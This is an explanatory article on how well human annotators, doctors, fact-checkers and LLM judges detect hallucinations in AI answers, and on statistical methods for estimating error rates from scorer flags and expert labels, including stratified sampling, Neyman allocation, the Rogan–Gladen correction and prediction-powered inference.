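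The items also suited the agents, because a search can find the original of a swapped name or altered number, and a language model had already approved the true items. Natural errors are often vaguer. To check one report's claim that reinforcement learning was the "most promising approach" to a scheduling problem, the expert had to survey recent reviews, and concluded that the evidence did not settle it. The experiment also had no group that rechecked its labels without an agent, so some of the gain may come from rechecking alone.

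#### Agents as auditors

Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with three agents in place of the experts. Each agent judged the hidden items alone, then audited the other two. In every pairing, the labels after the audit were more accurate than the audited agent's own labels. Weaker agents auditing stronger ones did about as well as stronger agents auditing weaker ones, which suggests that the available evidence mattered more than the auditor's skill in weighing it.

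The team plans to let agents make most future updates and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. This is reasonable for errors that a search can confirm or rule out. The test result gives weaker support for using agents on natural errors, because the test used the same items, most of which were planted. Two of the three agents also ran on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes.

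### What annotators and GPT-5 missed

Cecil and Freedman studied errors in ordinary chatbot answers. Their dataset, MDHJudgments (September 2026), contains 541 answers from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. In 140 cases, the prompt told the model to insert an error. The medical professionals, students and AI researchers described above did the first pass, marking whether each section (usually a paragraph or list item) contained an error. Misstated certainty, risk or urgency counted as errors, so the definition is broader than hallucination.

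The annotators agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for sections. This measure is read on the same scale as kappa but works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The annotators unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had at least two annotators.

To find out who was right, Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 judge the sections, then collected 834 where something pointed to an error:

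| Why the section entered the pool | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Annotators found an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Doctors and fact-checkers then adjudicated these sections separately. The 21 doctors were general practitioners who judged from their own knowledge. The 156 fact-checkers had passed a fact-checking test and had to find a source, but they did not need medical training. The next table compares the annotators and the judges with each group's verdicts. The last two rows give median results from nine new runs that did not contribute findings to the pool.

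| Checker | Recall, doctors' verdicts | Recall, fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision, doctors' verdicts | Precision, fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026), new runs | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

A single annotator missed about four errors in five. The missed errors were not all trivial, since doctors called 35% of the pooled sections seriously wrong before reading anyone's comments. GPT-5 did much better but still failed to flag 173 sections that doctors judged wrong and 115 that fact-checkers judged wrong. The true share of errors caught is probably lower for every annotator and model, because errors that no annotator or judge noticed were usually left out of the pool.

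GPT-5 would have looked useless if it had been judged only against the annotators' unanimous verdicts. Its precision by that standard was 2%, because nearly all the errors it found were ones that at least one annotator had missed.

The adjudication process pushed doctors toward finding errors, however. The instructions told them that earlier reviewers had noticed issues with each section. Doctors who saw no error, or who needed to do more research, then read the reviewers' comments and judged the section again "assuming the comments are correct". This raised the share of verdicts that found an error from 65% to 85%. Some doctors did learn from the comments. One had accepted a section that said both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis cause greasy stools, and after reading GPT-5's objection wrote, "I was initially wrong". But doctors who assume the comments are correct will also accept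 mistaken ones, so GPT-5's precision measured against the doctors' verdicts is probably too high.

### High agreement with an alpha near zero

Two doctors independently adjudicated 114 of the sections. They agreed on 81% of them, yet alpha was only 0.05. The formula explains why:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate to expect if someone shuffled the same verdicts at random among the sections. The doctors both found an error in 90 sections, both found none in two, and disagreed on 22. Observed disagreement is therefore 22/114, or 0.193. Of their 228 verdicts, 202 were "error" and 26 were "no error", so the chance that two verdicts drawn at random would differ is

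*D*ₑ = 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227) = 0.203.

Alpha is 1 − 0.193/0.203, or about 0.05. The doctors disagreed almost as often as shuffled verdicts would.

Knowing one doctor's verdict barely helps predict the other's. The second doctor found an error 89% of the time when the first had found one, and 85% of the time when the first had found none.

The imbalance comes partly from the pool, which contains sections already marked as suspect. If the verdicts had divided evenly between "error" and "no error", the same 81% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.62. Doctors might therefore disagree less on a random sample of answers, but the low alpha does mean that one doctor's decision to clear a suspect section is weak evidence that the section is correct.

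Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, for an alpha of about 0.15. They leaned toward finding errors, while pairs of first-pass annotators agreed 85% of the time, almost always that a section had no error. Doctors and fact-checkers also disagreed. When a chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue, a fact-checker found no evidence for the claim and called it a fabrication, but a doctor considered it correct.

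### Patients and clinicians

In Hussain and colleagues' mental health study, licensed providers matched the labels less well than members of the public did. The full comparison covers five groups and uses F1 scores rather than accuracy.

| Group | People | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients with a mental health diagnosis | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
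| Licensed mental health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |

Hussain and colleagues suggest that living with mental health problems gives patients and carers a valuable perspective, but that would not explain why the general public scored highest.

The way participants were selected makes any explanation doubtful. The study began with 233 people and removed everyone whose F1 was below 0.2, which left 55, including one administrator who is not in the table. Only about 2% of the responses contained a hallucination, so someone who read 50 of them would expect to see about one. Missing it would give an F1 of 0 and exclude that person. The filter therefore selected people partly for luck in which responses they were given, and it may have removed more people from some groups than from others. The scores don't show that patients are better reviewers than clinicians,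 but they also don't support the assumption that a license alone makes someone good at this task.

### Whether people are still the standard

If people miss this many errors, their labels may not be a reliable way to judge whether a scorer is right. In 2024 Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the crowd workers right in 19.

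OpenAI made a similar argument in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) about the language model with web access that it used to grade GPT-5's responses for hallucinations. It reported that people who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims or the raters' qualifications, and 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the grader and raters would agree by chance.

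Crowd workers are not experts, so Huang and colleagues provide a stronger test by comparing their agent, DeepFact-Eval, with ExpertQA, whose labels came from experts. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Fourteen of the disputed sentences stated no checkable fact. The team gave 30 of the other 76 to new experts, who saw neither the old label nor the agent's verdict. The new experts agreed with the agent on 28. The result was less one-sided on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The experts compared the agent's explanation with the dataset's for 17 disputed claims, without knowing which was which. They could decide only ten, and preferred the dataset's explanation in six of those.

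The other reply is that judges miss errors that people catch. Cecil and Freedman applied their method to MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers with expert labels. Doctors found errors in 32 of 59 sections that the dataset had marked as wrong and GPT-5 had passed. They also found errors in 51 of 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset treated as correct. Cecil and Freedman defined error more broadly than MedExpert did, so MedExpert's annotators were not mistaken about some of those 51.

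Every claim that a machine beats human labelers rests on a second human judgement. Wei and colleagues, OpenAI, and Huang and colleagues all relied on people with more time, or with both sides' arguments, to decide who was right. The evidence is strong that one person's quick verdict should no longer count as the truth, but it does not show that an automated scorer can replace a careful review in which experts see the evidence from both sides.

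### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict

Showing reviewers the automated scorer's work can help them find errors, but it can also lead them to repeat the scorer's mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reported that people checking facts relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when these were wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output cause the problem. They built the fact-checker at Google DeepMind and ran it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. It was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for the average crowd worker. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on only about 60%, and people did better. The researchers showed different groups of crowd workers different parts of its output on these 280 sentences.

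Workers who saw only search results and quotations from web pages improved their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, their accuracy did not fall. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% accuracy when the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

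In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with the verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than they were alone.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar difference between explanations and sources. People checking AI answers about a document accepted more answers when a language model explained them, and fewer when they saw relevant passages, than when they had only the document. But passages can leave out necessary context, and for lists and summaries, people with passages were slightly less accurate than people with only the full document. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

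Expertise reduces over-reliance on automated suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and wrong more often than a real product's should be, and reading an image is different from checking a claim. Still, the fall is large enough that evaluators should expect some of the same effect when experts review text.

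Huang and colleagues' experts were much harder to mislead, giving up four of 23 correct answers. They had already reached a verdict without the machine, they could check the agent's evidence, and they knew that both sides made mistakes. Their gain is good evidence for showing experts the machine's argument after they have recorded a verdict, but not evidence for showing it earlier.

### When to hide the verdict

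In an audit that measures the scorer, experts need to give their first verdicts blind, before they see the scorer's. In the invented dataset, the scorer catches 210 false claims and accepts 90. If experts see that it accepted those 90 and let a third of them pass, they find only 60, and the scorer's measured recall rises from 70% to 78% although the scorer has not changed. If they also wrongly confirm a tenth of its 485 false alarms, its measured precision rises from 30% to 37%. The clinician in the cardiology audit avoided this problem by reviewing accepted claims blind. Fan and colleagues' annotator, however, saw the judge's verdicts on legal cases before deciding.

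Experts can sometimes guess the scorer's verdict even when it isn't shown. A batch made up only of flagged claims reveals the verdict on every one, and so does an introduction like the one Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators read. To prevent this, evaluators should mix flagged and accepted claims in the same batch and describe them all the same way.

If the aim is to correct as many labels as possible, as in building a benchmark, the expert should record a verdict before seeing the automated scorer's verdict and reasoning, and then review them. If there is time for only one review, Jain and colleagues' results support showing the expert the retrieved passages without the scorer's verdict or reasoning, although the reviewers in their experiments were not experts.

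If an audit reopens only the claims on which the expert and the scorer disagreed, the revised labels can overstate that scorer's accuracy. Revision can bring the expert's labels closer to the scorer's but never further away, and the audit misses any error that both made, like most of the 16 hidden items that the DeepFact experts and the first agent both got wrong. The second expert should therefore also do a blind review of a random sample of the claims on which the first expert and the scorer agreed.

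## Estimating the error rate from machine scores and expert labels

Evaluators collect expert labels to find errors that someone will then fix and to measure how common errors are. Which claims experts label depends on the purpose. Suppose experts have time to label 500 of the 10,000 claims in the invented dataset. The scorer flagged 210 of the 300 false claims and 485 true ones, and it accepted the other 90 false claims.

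### Finding errors and measuring them

Experts who want to find errors should read flagged claims. About 30% of these are false, so experts would find about 151 errors by labeling 500 of them, compared with about five by labeling 500 accepted claims.

However, labels on flagged claims alone can give only a minimum for the error rate, because they leave out the 90 missed errors. Even if experts read all 695 flagged claims, they would find 210 errors and report a rate of 2.1%, when the true rate is 3%. Labeling more flagged claims would make the estimate misleadingly precise. After 500 labels, the 95% interval would run from about 1.95% to 2.25%, which excludes the true rate.

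Measuring the rate therefore requires a random sample of all claims. In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. Five hundred random claims would contain about 15 errors, a tenth as many as the flagged claims would yield, but the share of errors among them is right on average. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

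√(*e* (1 − *e*) / *n*) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) = 0.76 percentage points,

where *e* is the error rate and *n* the number of labels. About 95% of such samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, in this case between roughly 1.5% and 4.5%. (This formula and those below ignore a small gain from never drawing the same claim twice.)

### Sampling flagged and accepted claims separately

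A simple random sample of 500 claims contains about 35 flagged ones, but by chance it could contain 24 or 46. Since flagged claims are far more likely to be false, a sample with too many of them will usually overestimate the error rate. Evaluators can remove this source of error by treating flagged and accepted claims as two strata and deciding in advance how many to draw from each.

They then combine the two results with the stratified mean:

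estimate = *W*₁*ȳ*₁ + *W*₂*ȳ*₂,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the shares of all claims that are flagged (0.0695) and accepted (0.9305), and *ȳ*₁ and *ȳ*₂ are the shares of errors that experts find in the two samples. Suppose experts label 130 flagged claims and find 39 errors, then label 370 accepted claims and find 4. The estimate is

0.0695 × 39/130 + 0.9305 × 4/370 = 3.1%.

The weights are essential. Someone who simply divided the 43 errors by the 500 labels would report 8.6%.

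The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

*W*₁²*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*S*₂²/*n*₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of labels and *S* is the standard deviation of the expert labels within a stratum. For a stratum in which a share *p* of claims is false, *S* = √(*p* (1 − *p*)). Among flagged claims *p* is 0.302 and *S* is 0.459. Among accepted claims *p* is 0.0097 and *S* is 0.098.

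With labels in proportion to the size of each stratum, experts read 35 flagged claims and 465 accepted ones, and the standard error falls from 0.76 to 0.69 points. The best split follows from asking what one more label is worth. Moving a label from the accepted to the flagged stratum lowers the first term of the variance by about *W*₁²*S*₁²/*n*₁² and raises the second by about *W*₂²*S*₂²/*n*₂². While the first amount is larger, the move pays. The best split is therefore the one at which the two amounts are equal, which means

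*n*₁ / *n*₂ = *W*₁*S*₁ / *W*₂*S*₂.

This is the Neyman allocation. *W*₁*S*₁ is 0.0319 and *W*₂*S*₂ is 0.0911, so flagged claims get 0.0319/0.1230, or 26%, of the labels. Experts therefore label about 130 flagged and 370 accepted claims, which gives a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 960 labels to reach the same standard error.

| Use of 500 labels | Flagged claims read | Accepted claims read | Errors found | Standard error |
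|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 500 | 0 | 151 | Cannot estimate the full rate |
| Simple random sample | about 35 | about 465 | 15 | 0.76 points |
| Proportional strata | 35 | 465 | 15 | 0.69 points |
| Neyman allocation | 130 | 370 | 43 | 0.55 points |

Flagged claims make up 7% of the dataset but get 26% of the labels, because experts' verdicts on them vary much more. Accepted claims still get most of the labels, because there are so many of them that a small mistake about their error rate has a large effect on the overall estimate. Each error found among the 370 labeled accepted claims adds a quarter of a percentage point to the estimate, compared with a twentieth of a point for each error among the 130 labeled flagged claims. An evaluator who needs every flagged error fixed anyway could have experts read all 695 flagged claims as well as the 370 accepted ones. The 565 extra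 labels would reduce the standard error only from 0.55 to 0.47 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted claims.

### Correcting the flag rate

If evaluators already know how often the scorer is right, they can estimate the error rate without labeling any new claims. Written with recall *r* and specificity *s* (the share of true claims that the scorer accepts), the earlier formula for the scorer's flag rate is

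*q* = *r e* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *e*:

*e* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. In the invented dataset, the flag rate is 6.95%, recall is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95, so the estimated error rate is 0.0195/0.65, or 3.0%.

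When errors are rare, a small mistake about specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the evaluators assume a specificity of 0.96, the estimate rises to 4.5%. At 0.94 it falls to 1.5%, and at 0.93 it drops just below zero. A mistake about recall matters much less. Assuming a recall of 0.60 instead of 0.70 gives an estimate of 3.5%.

Few evaluators know specificity to within one point. Suppose they estimate it from 500 randomly chosen claims that experts have labeled. About 485 of those claims are true, so the standard error of the specificity is about 1 point, which alone adds 1.5 points to the standard error of the error rate. Estimating recall from the roughly 15 false claims raises the total to 1.57 points. That is twice the standard error from ignoring the scorer and counting the errors in the same 500 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes an adaptive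 way to allocate the calibration labels, which shortens the confidence interval. In this dataset, the best mix of about 470 true and 30 false claims would reduce the standard error only to 1.55 points.

The correction is therefore most useful when errors are common or a large set of older labels is available. As with escalation thresholds, older labels help only if the scorer behaves the same way on the new material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point and warns that the interval can widen sharply when the sum of recall and specificity is only slightly above 1, because the correction's denominator is then close to zero.

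*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. To get an interval, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. Each repetition redrew the 82 papers at random and varied recall and specificity as much as samples of 70 and 94 would. This is sound practice because the interval then includes the uncertainty about the judge. But three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, so the same calibration would be nearly useless for measuring something that occurs 3% of the time.

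If an automated scorer flags nothing, its flag rate cannot be corrected to estimate the true error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle customers' transactions, reports a batch in which the judge found no errors. A flawless agent and a judge that misses every error would both produce this result, so the study concludes that it puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The study also notes that recall and the flag rate must refer to the same unit. Its own recall of about 0.2 was measured on patterns of error, while its flag rate was measured on single turns of conversation, so it presents its corrected rates only as illustrations. The same mismatch occurs when recall is measured on whole responses and the flag rate on claims.

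### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, does not need separate estimates of recall and specificity. It starts from the scorer's average over all claims and adds the average difference between expert and scorer on the labeled ones. A later version, PPI++, controls how far the estimate relies on the scorer. For a random sample it is

estimate = *ȳ* + λ (*q* − *q*ₛ),

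where *ȳ* is the share of errors in the sample, *q* the flag rate over all claims, *q*ₛ the flag rate within the sample, and λ the weight given to the scorer. Setting λ to 0 ignores the scorer, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

Suppose a random sample of 500 claims contains 17 errors (3.4%) and 40 flagged claims (8.0%). The flag rate over the whole dataset is 6.95%, so the sample has too many flagged claims and probably too many errors. With λ at 1, the estimate falls by the full difference of 1.05 percentage points to 2.35%, which is too large an adjustment because only about 30% of flagged claims are errors.

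The best λ for this dataset is 0.29, the difference between the error rates of flagged and accepted claims, and it gives an estimate of 3.1%. Over many samples, the standard error is 0.69 points with this λ, 0.76 points with expert labels alone, and 1.06 points with the original method, which sets λ to 1. The original method does worse than expert labels alone because the scorer makes 575 mistakes in a dataset with only 300 errors, so the corrections add more noise than the scorer's information removes.

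Proportional strata give the same standard error, 0.69 points, because both methods use the fact that flagged claims are more often false. Combining them therefore doesn't lower the standard error further. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that first replaces each verdict with the average expert label for claims with that verdict, here 0.30 for a flag and 0.01 for an acceptance. For yes-or-no labels, this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

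A scorer that gives a probability provides more information than one that gives only a yes or no. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classify opinionated news sentences, hate speech and protest events, then estimated how these differed between groups such as left-leaning and centrist outlets. With PPI-style correction, keeping the models' probabilities reduced the typical error of the estimates by 3.40% to 20.80% compared with keeping only the most likely category. Probabilities did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset with this correction, but in only five without any human labels.

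Their results also show that relying fully on the scorer can make estimates worse. On hate speech and protest events, PPI-style correction with single-category labels from any of the three models gave less accurate estimates than the human labels alone. When Wang and Li used the human labels to learn how to use the models' probabilities, the estimates were better than those from the human labels alone in all nine cases.

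### Choosing claims one by one

Evaluators can also give each claim its own chance of selection, so that experts read more of the claims on which the scorer is likely to be wrong. This is called active sampling. To keep the estimate right on average, they divide each correction by the chance that the claim had of being selected:

estimate = average over all claims of [ *g* + (*y* − *g*) *z* / π ].

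Here *g* is the scorer's score for the claim, *y* is the expert's label, and π is the chance that the claim is selected for expert review. If an expert labeled the claim, *z* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. An unlabeled claim contributes only its score. If a claim had a 4% chance of selection and the expert finds that the scorer missed an error, the correction counts 25 times, once for the claim itself and 24 times for similar claims that no expert labeled.

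How many labels to buy depends on what they cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best policy for a fixed budget that has to pay for both scores and expert labels. If every claim has the same chance of selection, the best chance is

π = √( (*c*ₛ / *c*ₑ) × *M* / (*V* − *M*) ),

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₑ are the costs of a score and an expert label, *M* is the average squared difference between the two, and *V* is the variance of the expert labels. If *M* is close to *V* or above it, the scorer is no help and experts should label every claim that the budget allows.

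In the invented dataset, *V* is 0.029. With yes-or-no verdicts, *M* is the share of claims the scorer gets wrong, which is 0.0575. This is larger than *V*, so the policy is to ignore the scorer. If the evaluators replace each verdict with 0.30 or 0.01, *M* falls to 0.024. When an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a score, the best chance of selection is then about 6.5%.

If the chance of expert review can differ between claims, it should be proportional to the square root of the score's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. At the same costs, experts would read about 20% of flagged claims and 4% of accepted ones, or about 520 in all. The split between the strata is the same as in the Neyman allocation, since both rules assign more labels where experts' verdicts vary most. By Angelopoulos and colleagues' formulas, this policy would match the precision of an experts-only evaluation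 at 54% of the cost.

That figure assumes that the evaluators already know the scorer's error rates. In practice they have to estimate them, and Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways. In the first, they used settings from comparisons between other chatbots to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Active sampling needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five points, though a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, provided the "expert" labels in that test. In the second, they labeled all of the first 200 items and estimated the settings from those. The gains were smaller, and on human labels of question-answering systems, choosing items by the scorer's uncertainty was only slightly better than giving every item the same chance of selection. A version given the scorer's true errors often did much better, so the weak point was the scorer's estimate of its own uncertainty.

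### How much the extra steps gain

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (October 2026) compared these methods on data that already had every human label. They could therefore hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare the estimate with the known answer, repeating this thousands of times. Three of the datasets record which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with scores from Mistral-Small-3.2 (2025) and Qwen3.8-27B (2026). The fourth contains answers with cited evidence from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, and the methods estimated the share of a system's answers that the evidence supported. Its scores came from AutoAIS, a scorer released with the dataset in 2022.

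The main tests used labels for a quarter of the items. The starting method sorted items by score into ten bins, sampled each bin in proportion to its size and took the stratified mean. Without the bins, the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and nearly three times as high for one question-answering system.

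Correction added little after binning, because the bins had already captured most of the information in the scores. Even with the best possible weights, which can't be known without all the labels, it reduced squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. When Liu and colleagues estimated the weights from the sampled labels, as a real evaluator would have to, the gain on the preference datasets disappeared. Without bins, the same kind of correction reduced squared error on those datasets by about 5% to 38%.

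RobustASI, a recent method for item-by-item active sampling, beat a weaker baseline, its own uniform version, on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat a stronger one, proportional sampling from ten bins, on only four. It also went over its label budget in about 48% of runs because it controls only the expected number of labels.

#### Learning the split from a pilot

The best way to split labels between strata depends on how much experts' verdicts vary within each one. Evaluators don't know this in advance, but they can estimate it by spending some of their labels on a pilot. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the budget this way. Splits based only on the pilot had higher squared error than splits based only on the scores for all 19 systems. Averaging the two splits did better than the score-based split for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%. On the preference datasets, averaging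 helped in only one of eight cases.

The intervals around the improved estimates were unreliable. They should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. When the splits were based on the pilot alone, that figure fell as low as 75.24%.

Part of the reason is bias from using the pilot twice, first to allocate further labels and then to estimate the error rate. If the pilot happens to find no errors in a stratum, the rule assigns few further labels there, so the pilot dominates that stratum's average and the estimate tends to stay too low. If the pilot happens to find several errors, the rule assigns many more labels, which tend to pull the high estimate back toward the true rate. An evaluation of rare hallucinations would therefore tend to report too low a rate.

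The other reason is that small samples often produce uncertainty estimates that are too low. For the splits based on the pilot alone, Liu and colleagues replaced the estimated interval widths with the correct ones, and coverage rose to between 86.76% and 95.06%. Removing the bias as well brought coverage to about 95%. Evaluators who need a trustworthy interval are better off setting the split before collecting any labels.

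Liu and colleagues recommend that teams without relevant older labels start with five to ten bins, proportional sampling and the stratified mean. Using fewer bins works better when labels are scarce. With 100 labels, using ten bins for each of four kinds of task left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and five bins gave a lower error.

### Why confident scores can misdirect labels

A score-based split assumes that experts' verdicts vary little where the scorer is confident. If a scorer gives every answer in a bin a 0.99 probability of being supported, the expected standard deviation of the human labels is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.10, so the bin gets few labels. For one question-answering system, the top bin had scores close to 1, but people judged only 77% of its answers to be supported, so the actual standard deviation was 0.42. The rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, and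 the squared error of the overall estimate rose by 71.7%.

For another system, the same rule roughly halved the squared error. All the human labels in that system's five lowest bins were the same, so labels there were wasted, and the rule moved them to other bins. The score-based split improved the estimate for 13 of the 19 systems and worsened it for 6. Liu and colleagues also artificially changed the scorers' confidence. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

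Overconfidence about accepted claims does the most harm in a hallucination evaluation. Suppose the scorer in the invented dataset gives each claim it accepts a 99.99% probability of being true, when only 99% of them are true. The Neyman formula would then assign 387 labels to flagged claims and only 113 to accepted ones. The standard error would be 0.87 percentage points, larger than that of a simple random sample. In a third of such evaluations, experts would find no false claims among the accepted ones they checked and would report an error rate of about 2.1%, as if they had read only flagged claims.

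Roughly estimating the miss rate from earlier audits is much safer than relying on the scorer's own confidence. If 1% of accepted claims are false but the evaluators assume 0.5% or 2%, the standard error rises only from 0.55 to 0.56 points.

### Random or low-confidence samples

Some researchers have people label only the items on which the scorer is least confident. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared this with random sampling for research that uses language models to label text and then tests a hypothesis, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. "LLM hacking" is their term for a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model or prompt. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o from 2024. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion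 for about 31% of hypotheses.

They tried three ways of choosing items for human labels:

- at random
- the items with the lowest stated confidence
- active sampling, based on a program that predicted the model's errors

The choice barely affected how often the conclusions were right. One likely reason is that the models' stated confidence poorly predicted their accuracy.

How the researchers used the human labels mattered much more. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, they found a nonexistent effect in about 10% of cases. This rose to at least 30% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Statistical correction brought the false findings back down, but it added up to 60 percentage points to the share of real effects they missed. A valid correction gives wider intervals because a hundred labels contain limited information.

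Despite this result, low-confidence sampling is still unsafe for measuring an error rate. Baumann and colleagues tested conclusions about relationships, and a method can correctly find which of two rates is higher while getting both rates wrong. Like escalation, low-confidence sampling misses confident errors. Random samples can include those errors, and they did as well as low-confidence samples in the comparison.

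### What changes when errors are rare

The October 2026 comparison is only a partial guide to hallucinations because it used preferences between two answers, which divide far more evenly than true and false claims do. Unequal splits help more when only a few percent of claims are false. In the invented dataset, moving from proportional strata to the Neyman allocation cuts squared error by 36%, a larger gain than the score-based splits achieved on any of the preference datasets. This is possible because flagged and accepted claims have very different error rates.

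Whether a scorer's verdicts can stand in for expert labels depends on how many mistakes it makes relative to the number of real hallucinations. In Lin and colleagues' peer-review test, which contained only 20 real hallucinations, the trained detector made about 252 mistakes, so full-strength correction with its verdicts would have given a much worse estimate than the expert labels alone. Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, made about six mistakes, and correction with its verdicts would have needed only about a third as many expert labels for the same precision. A recent model that rarely raises false alarms can therefore save a lot of expert time even when hallucinations are rare, although 20 hallucinations are too few to determine how much.

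Intervals also become less reliable because they rest on only a few errors. With 370 labels on accepted claims, experts would find between three and four missed errors on average, but in about one evaluation in 37 they would find none. The usual formula would then treat the error rate among accepted claims as exactly zero and give an interval of about 1.5% to 2.7% for the overall error rate, which excludes the true 3%. The Clopper–Pearson formula used for escalation thresholds avoids this. For no errors in 370 claims, its two-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.0%, which is consistent with the 90 missed errors.

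### If the expert labels are wrong

All of these methods estimate the error rate that experts would report if they labeled every claim. If the experts are wrong, the estimate will be biased towards their mistakes, and collecting more labels will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

Suppose experts recognize 80% of false claims and wrongly reject 1% of true ones. Labeling all 10,000 claims, they would report

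0.80 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 3.4%.

This is close to the true 3% only because the errors the experts miss nearly offset the true claims they wrongly reject. If they never rejected a true claim, they would report 2.4%. If they also caught only a fifth of errors, like the first-pass annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study, they would report 0.6%.

Wrong rejections distort the estimate most among claims the scorer accepted, where real errors are rarest. In the Neyman sample, experts who wrongly reject 1% of true claims would reject about four of the 370 accepted claims by mistake and about three correctly. More than half of their rejections would therefore be wrong, and each wrong one would add a quarter of a percentage point to the estimated error rate. At the pace of Fan and colleagues' annotators, a second expert can check all seven or so rejected claims in well under an hour. Mixing in a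 random sample of the claims the first expert accepted keeps this review blind and provides an estimate of how many errors the first expert missed.

Evaluators can also correct the experts' rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, after measuring the experts' recall and specificity on items with known answers. With the figures above, (0.0337 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) recovers the true 3.0%. But 100 known true claims would estimate a specificity of 0.99 only to within about two percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise for an error rate of 3%. Planted errors can also make the experts look better than they are.

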